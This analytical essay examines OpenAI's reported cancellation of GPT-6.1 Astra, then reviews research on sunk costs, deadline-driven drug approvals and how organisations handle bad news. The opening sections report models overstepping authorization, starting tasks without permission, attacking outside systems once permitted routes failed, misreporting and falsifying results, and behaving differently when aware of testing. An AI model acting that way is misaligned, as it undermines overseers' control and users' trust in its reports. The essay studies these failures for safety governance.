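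Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had become less "lazy" but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users, and on both points it did worse than the model already on sale. A Greek summary of the Journal's report, Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, adds that the model started tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

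Jain described a trade-off between avoiding these faults and persistence. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use for long tasks, but training it to keep going can also teach it to treat a refused permission as one more obstacle. The same tendency may explain AISI's result, since Astra attacked outsiders in exercises where the permitted approach had already failed. If so, OpenAI will probably face the problem again, because persistence is much of what its customers are paying for.

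The size of the decline is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly. Free Press Journal notes that the Journal's report did not identify the two evaluations in which the model did worse. Jain called the bar for released models "extremely high" but did not define it. OpenAI published hundreds of results for GPT-6 Astra, whereas the public case for cancelling GPT-6.1 consists mostly of one official's description. There is no obvious reason to doubt that description, since companies seldom invent faults in their own products.

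OpenAI said it would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The cancellation therefore left OpenAI without a new flagship for two to six weeks longer than planned.

### Why OpenAI released one and cancelled the other

Part of the explanation is that a company can restrict a model's dangerous ability more easily than its bad conduct. OpenAI could reserve Astra's hacking skills for customers it had vetted. Vetting does not help when a model misreports its work, because the people it misleads are honest users.

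That difference is only partial, because safeguards can also improve conduct. In OpenAI's workplace tests, rules about when to ask for approval cut harmful outcomes with GPT-5.6 Sol from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent of runs. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model's good conduct can also be one of the safeguards. To release a Critical model, OpenAI has to show that the model is unlikely to cause severe harm by itself, and one way is to show that it reliably follows instructions. GPT-6.1 was probably Critical too, since it was an improved version of GPT-6 Astra, which was. Worse conduct would have weakened the argument that had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra. But Jain attributed the cancellation to the company's standards for its users, and the published accounts do not mention the framework.

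The comparison with the previous model explains more of the difference between the two decisions. In the rule (p − q) × L > D + C, p is the probability of serious misconduct if OpenAI releases the new model, and q is the probability if it keeps selling the old one. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests, so on those figures p was lower than q, and holding Astra back would have kept a worse-behaved model in use. GPT-6.1 behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra, so p was higher than q, which favoured holding it back.

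The weakness of deciding this way is that it counts incidents without weighing their severity. Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the average Astra incident does more than 73 / 34 ≈ 2.1 times as much harm, total harm rises even though incidents fall by about half. That is quite possible for a model that can break into well-defended systems. The comparison also depends on the test, since Astra did worse than its predecessors on AISI's evaluation.

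OpenAI also had more alternatives in September than in August. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Cancelling GPT-6.1 meant giving up an upgrade, whereas cancelling Astra in August would have left the company competing against Anthropic's newest models with GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Semafor, 2026) reports that OpenAI was trying to regain the lead at the time. NASA also had an alternative to Starliner, which it could leave empty because Dragon was available.

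The release dates explain less of the difference. OpenAI had announced no date for Astra when it reported the first finding, and the October plan for GPT-6.1 seems to have been internal until the Journal reported that it had been dropped. The cost of reversal, C, was therefore low in both cases, which helps to explain why OpenAI could hold both models but not why it cancelled only one. The conference may have added some pressure to show something new, but any such pressure did not prevent the cancellation.

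Recent incidents probably made OpenAI more cautious. By late September it had to answer for the Hugging Face break-in and for another model's access to an Australian health database, and it was in the middle of its second training pause. Sam Altman had also joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development. If GPT-6.1 had overstepped its permissions and broken into a system, OpenAI would have had to explain why it released a model that had shown this fault in testing. The company would have borne more of the loss L itself, which gave it a stronger reason to hold the release.

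The fallback and the comparison with the previous model seem the best explanations, although two decisions by one company are too few to show which mattered more. Both also limit how much credit the cancellation deserves. OpenAI has shown that it will drop a model that behaves worse than the one it already sells, when the one on sale is new and competitive, but it has not yet had to drop its best model for behaving badly.

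### What outsiders could check

On the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report, but the system card contains only a summary of it. OpenAI withheld the rest partly because it could help attackers.

Outside testers had little time to add evidence, and Apollo Research had three days. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI reported that limited time made some of its work less thorough, and it could not finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts on its own. OpenAI had promised more time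 after giving its own staff a single week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in 2024, but the outside testers of Astra, a far more dangerous model, were still rushed.

Government testing in the United States was voluntary, and OpenAI chose to tell the White House about the delay. In the week of OpenAI's first announcement, the Trump administration briefed selected companies on a plan for testing models before release. According to Axios, the administration had not decided how long a review would take, who would carry it out or what level of risk would count as a threat to national security.

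Companies have some legal obligations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet new requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, but the company can rewrite that framework itself.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company as embedded assessors, within an agreed scope. They publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Like METR's team at Anthropic, they have no authority to hold a release. A delay matters more for them than for an ordinary research group because AI companies now replace their models every few weeks. If a critical report appears two months after a model's launch, customers may already be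 using a newer model.

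## What experiments and statistics show about deadlines, sunk costs and bad news

OpenAI had several possible reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and a single case cannot show which mattered most. The other cases have the same weakness. They differed in the size of the commitment, the strength of the evidence and the people in charge, and nobody can test whether the decision to launch Challenger would have changed with a less demanding customer.

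An experiment can isolate one cause. For example, researchers can give two groups the same project and the same bad results, but tell one group, chosen at random, that it has already spent millions. If the groups decide differently, and they are large enough to rule out luck, being told about the spending caused the difference. The money in such experiments is usually imaginary, however. Statistics on actual decisions involve real stakes, but organisations don't set deadlines at random, so something other than the deadline may explain the decisions.

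Many of the experiments report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At a d of 0.5, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

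### People who chose the failing investment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive with money to invest. Some chose which of a company's two divisions should receive $10 million, while others were told that an earlier executive had chosen. All of them then saw the divisions' results over five years and divided another $20 million between the two. The students who gave the most to the division chosen earlier were those who had chosen it themselves and seen it fail. Staw thought they were justifying themselves, since cutting the money would have meant admitting a mistake.

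Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people online. The table shows the average amount participants put into the division chosen first.

| | Chose it themselves | Inherited the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Division did badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

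In the replication, people gave more money to a division they had chosen themselves, with an effect of 0.41, close to Staw's 0.49. But they gave less to a failing division than to a successful one, whereas Staw's students had given more. Having chosen the division also made no more difference after failure than after success, so the replication does not support the idea that failure makes people increase their commitment.

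Even in the part that replicated, some of the extra money may reflect people's opinions of the divisions rather than bias. People who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who inherited a choice would have picked the other.

Michał Białek and two colleagues, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. They left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down the reasons for their first choice. If giving reasons helps commit people to a choice, this omission could explain the missing effect. It would also make Staw's result more relevant to a public launch, which usually comes with public reasons.

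### The nearly finished aircraft

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports the best-known experiment on sunk costs (money already spent that no decision can recover). Students imagined running a company that had spent most of a $10 million budget on developing an aeroplane that radar could not detect. With the project 90 per cent complete, a rival started selling a faster and cheaper version. When asked whether to spend the last 10 per cent of the budget, 41 of 48 students said yes. Only 10 of 60 said yes in another group, who were asked whether to put $1 million into the same idea when they had not yet spent anything on it.

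In Arkes and Blumer's experiment, 85 per cent of participants who had already invested in a plane chose to spend more on it, against 17 per cent of those who had not. This is a d of about 1.9, which is very large for a psychology experiment. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups for the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested put it at 41 per cent on average and the others at 34. This gap is much smaller, with a d of about 0.3, but it matters more for safety decisions because it concerns what people believe and not only what they are willing to do. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or whether people became optimistic to justify continuing.

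In another experiment by the same researchers, a university theatre randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay full price or one of two discounted prices. Over the first five plays, the 18 people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each of the discount groups. The groups did not differ reliably over the last five plays. The early result only just passed a lenient statistical test, so it is suggestive at best.

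*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from sunk-cost experiments and found an average effect of 0.50 overall and 0.44 for decisions about continuing a project. The effect in the aircraft experiment is therefore about four times as large as researchers usually find. Results also varied much more than chance would explain. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a larger effect for IT projects than for others.

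Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) compared the many proposed causes of escalation in a wider meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* takes their results as evidence that escalation is several different behaviours, from protecting one's image to continuing for lack of a better option, and that some of them are quite rational. Arkes and Blumer attributed the sunk-cost effect to people's dislike of appearing wasteful. Zhu and Feldman's replication with 659 people, *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, found support for an effect of waste.

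### When finishing is sensible

Money already spent should not affect a decision, but the progress it has often bought should. Suppose the inferior plane would still bring in $2 million in total sales. Spending $10 million to build it from nothing would be foolish, but once $9 million has been spent, spending the last $1 million brings in $1 million more than it costs. A sensible person could therefore finish the plane and still agree that starting it was a mistake.

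Arkes and Blumer's comparisons do not rule this out. In one, both groups had $1 million left to spend, but the first would get a $10 million plane for it and the second a $1 million plane. In another, both groups would get a $10 million plane, but the second had to pay for all of it. No comparison kept both the plane and the remaining cost the same.

Garland and Conlon (1998) separated the effect of money already spent from that of the share of work completed, in studies with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and MBA students. Completion strongly affected willingness to invest, but the usual sunk-cost effect did not appear. They argued that the goal of finishing a project gradually replaces its other goals. That would be a separate bias, although some of the enthusiasm for nearly finished projects is justified because less spending remains.

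*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* also gives an argument from the economist Preston McAfee and colleagues that when nobody knows a project's total cost, past spending is evidence about how much more it will need. A team drilling for water that it knows lies somewhere in the first 100 metres has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching it in the first metre, but a 1 in 10 chance in the next metre after 90 dry ones. If the team isn't sure there is water, 90 dry metres may instead mean there is none. Past spending is irrelevant to the chance of success only in the special case where that chance stays the same however much has been spent.

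None of this helps much with an adverse safety finding. Being nearly finished lowers the cost of reaching the launch, but not the probability that the launch will hurt someone, so completion does not belong on the left side of the rule p × L > D + C. A manager who doubts a safety finding because of the project's progress has confused the cost of finishing with the probability of harm.

### Reluctance to report, and reluctance to hear

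People pass on bad news less readily than good. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, students learned that another participant should phone home about either good or bad news. They passed on the good news more readily and more fully, although they had nothing to do with either. People working on a project have stronger reasons to stay silent, such as blame. *The critical point*, an article from the Project Management Institute, cites Jensen, Conlon and colleagues (2011), who argued that decision-makers increasingly conceal bad information as a project nears completion, which would leave managers least informed just before launch.

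Reluctance to report bad news is understandable. In eleven experiments reported in *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu found that people dislike those who bring bad news, even when the messenger plainly did not cause it. Recipients tended to suspect the messenger of wishing them ill, and disliked the messenger less when his or her good intentions were clear. Brian Urquhart may have met a similar reaction in 1944 when he presented his photographs of German tanks.

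Even a clear warning may not change a decision. The information-systems researchers Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson called this the "deaf effect" in 2006. In their experiment, participants received a warning about a troubled software project and decided whether to continue it. When the warning came from a more credible person, participants thought it more relevant and were less inclined to continue. Men saw less risk than women and were more likely to continue.

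It is reasonable to give more weight to a credible source, because a credible person's warning is better evidence. In a later experiment, Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur (2016) varied whether decision-makers saw an internal auditor as a partner or an opponent, and found that they were more willing to listen to a partner. That preference is harder to justify because the auditor's attitude does not change the facts in the report, although an opponent might exaggerate, so some extra caution is reasonable.

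To be heard, testers need good relations with the people whose plans they may upset, but those relations can make it harder to give an unwelcome answer. METR's evaluators at Anthropic face the same problem. Working beside Anthropic's staff may make managers more likely to believe the evaluators, but critics already think they are too close to the company.

### Near misses

A near miss is a success that could easily have been a disaster. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project. The manager always made the same decisions, but depending on the version, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped a fault by luck. People judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and much more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

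In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, and they chose to drive more often than the others. The earlier escapes should have made no difference, because everyone was given the same odds of damage.

Outside the laboratory, people aren't told the odds of failure, so past flights are worth learning from. It is a mistake to consider only whether the craft landed safely, because its condition afterwards can reveal much more, as it did with Orion's heat shield. A flight that offers slight reassurance because it landed safely can also be a serious warning because of the damage it sustained.

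Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less cautious about hurricanes after a near miss that looked like proof of resilience, but more cautious after one that drew attention to how nearly they had suffered damage. Incident reports could use this finding by describing what would have happened without good luck.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The largest body of real decisions in this literature comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve new medicines. Since 1992 it has agreed to target dates for its reviews in return for fees from drug companies. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, by 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. The FDA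 promised only a decision, so reviewers could still turn a drug down or ask for more evidence.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before their review deadlines had more safety problems later. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the deadlines sped up approval but might have unintended consequences for safety.

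The FDA immediately disputed the data. It could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter then corrected his data and added more recent cases. He admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings, the FDA's most serious label warnings, but said the agency had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

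| Drugs later withdrawn or given a black-box warning | Approved just before deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected analysis | 15% | 5% |

After the correction, drugs approved just before the deadline still had a higher risk than the others, but it was three times as high rather than nearly five. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the corrected numbers as 88 drugs approved just before the deadline and 226 others, so the percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs with problems. The difference between the percentages has a rough 95 per cent range of 2 to 18 percentage points. By these counts, 28 per cent of the drugs were approved just before the deadline, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined or dated approvals differently.

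The most obvious confounder is difficulty. Reviewers may finish easy applications early and need all the available time for drugs with worrying or complicated evidence. Those drugs would have more problems later even if nobody had hurried. Suppose hard-to-review drugs have a 20 per cent chance of serious trouble and easy ones 3 per cent. For difficulty alone to produce the corrected figures, about 71 per cent of the deadline drugs would have to be hard to review, compared with 12 per cent of the others. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the difference. Popularity could also distort the comparison, because doctors have more chances to discover rare side effects when more people take a drug.

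*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, 2021) avoids some of these problems by studying dates with no legal force. In several countries, approvals rise sharply in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times later had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. How hard a drug is to review has no obvious connection with the calendar, so these results are better evidence that rushing itself causes harm. They are not conclusive, because companies choose when to apply, and a rise in applications at one time of year can lead to a rise in approvals later.

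The two studies suggest that an organisation can let its standards slip before a deadline it is free to miss. They do not show that the deadlines did more harm than good, since patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug.

### How far the results apply to a launch

Sunk costs have a moderate effect on project decisions on average, but the effect is unreliable in any one setting. Personal responsibility has a smaller effect, or perhaps none. The near-miss results are closer to real launches because some of the participants worked at NASA. The threefold difference in the drug data is the most serious in practice, but the evidence that it is purely causal is the weakest.

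Experience seems to reduce sunk-cost bias only a little, and a manager's training can't be relied on to prevent it. In project decisions, Roth and colleagues found smaller effects among people who were not students, but no reliable benefit from familiarity with economics. Arkes and Blumer had earlier found that students who had taken economics courses were just as susceptible as those who had not.

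A more serious doubt is whether people still show the sunk-cost effect when the money is real. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants showed the effect in imaginary scenarios but the reverse in a task that measured their actual behaviour. Roth and colleagues describe a field experiment in Zambia in which families who had paid more for a water purifier used it no more than those who had paid less.

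Organisations may be more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy than individuals. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that the convincing examples come mostly from large organisations, where the people who decide to continue are often spending someone else's money. The Anglo-French airliner Concorde survived for years because stopping it would have been politically awkward for the people in charge, a pressure that experiments on individual students cannot reproduce.

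In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 people and found that others trusted decision-makers more if they stuck to a failing course, and that those who persisted were in fact more trustworthy. A manager who keeps a bad promise may therefore be protecting a valuable reputation, even if the organisation would be better off without the launch.

Most of these experiments are also a poor match for safety decisions, because they test whether people will put more money into something unprofitable, and the only loss is financial. A launch with an adverse finding may be very profitable and still dangerous to strangers. Managers could be more careful than the students were because they fear killing someone, or more eager to believe that the finding is wrong because they fear having a disaster on their record. The experiments do not show which reaction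 is more common.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), by William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin, reports an experiment that resembled a real launch decision. Managers launched an imaginary product and then decided whether to withdraw it after poor early results. Many kept it going, and better information at the time of the second decision did little to change this. Committing to a stopping rule before the launch worked better, as did giving the second decision to someone who had not made the first.

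A preset rule works by defining failure before anyone has a reason to prefer a particular answer. *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal* (Lee, Keil and Kasi, 2012) cites earlier research suggesting that people are also less willing to escalate their commitment after publicly announcing a spending limit. AI companies' published thresholds resemble such limits, except that the companies can rewrite them.

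People can also get around a rule by controlling the facts that trigger it. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* mentions a bank that tried to stop its loan officers from continuing to support bad loans. Some officers evaded the measures, though the bank still seems to have gained overall. If a poor rating brings in a reviewer, the person whose work would be reviewed has a reason to avoid giving one, so it is safer for someone else to give the rating.

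Evidence that a new decision-maker helps is less consistent. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, classes Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 test of changing who is responsible as mixed. One possible reason comes from Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), who found that early optimism about a product distorted how people read later results, even when those people had not made the original decision. A new manager who begins by reading the old team's sales forecasts may therefore inherit the team's bias. Showing the new manager the adverse finding before the case for launching would be an easy precaution, though it could create a bias in the other direction.

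An influential 1992 experiment found that holding people accountable for how they decide, instead of for how things turn out, reduced escalation of commitment. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the result with nearly identical materials, and then tried a stronger version of the measure. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records the replication as failed. Judging managers by their reasoning may still be fairer than judging them by luck, but it has not been reliably shown to reduce escalation.

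Outside reviewers have not promised the launch and have less to lose by opposing it. Kathryn Kadous and Lisa Sedor (2004) found that outside consultants could help prevent escalation of commitment. The benefit depends on what the organisation asks them to do. A reviewer asked only to improve a project may never consider whether it should continue. METR, for example, was not asked whether OpenAI should release its open model.

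Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the preferred plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that this generally led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation. Real disagreement seems to work better still. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) gave a business decision to 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already prefer, and including a member who truly preferred another option reduced this tendency more than appointing a devil's advocate did. An organisation with a worried tester would probably gain more by bringing that person into the meeting than by asking a colleague to act as devil's advocate.
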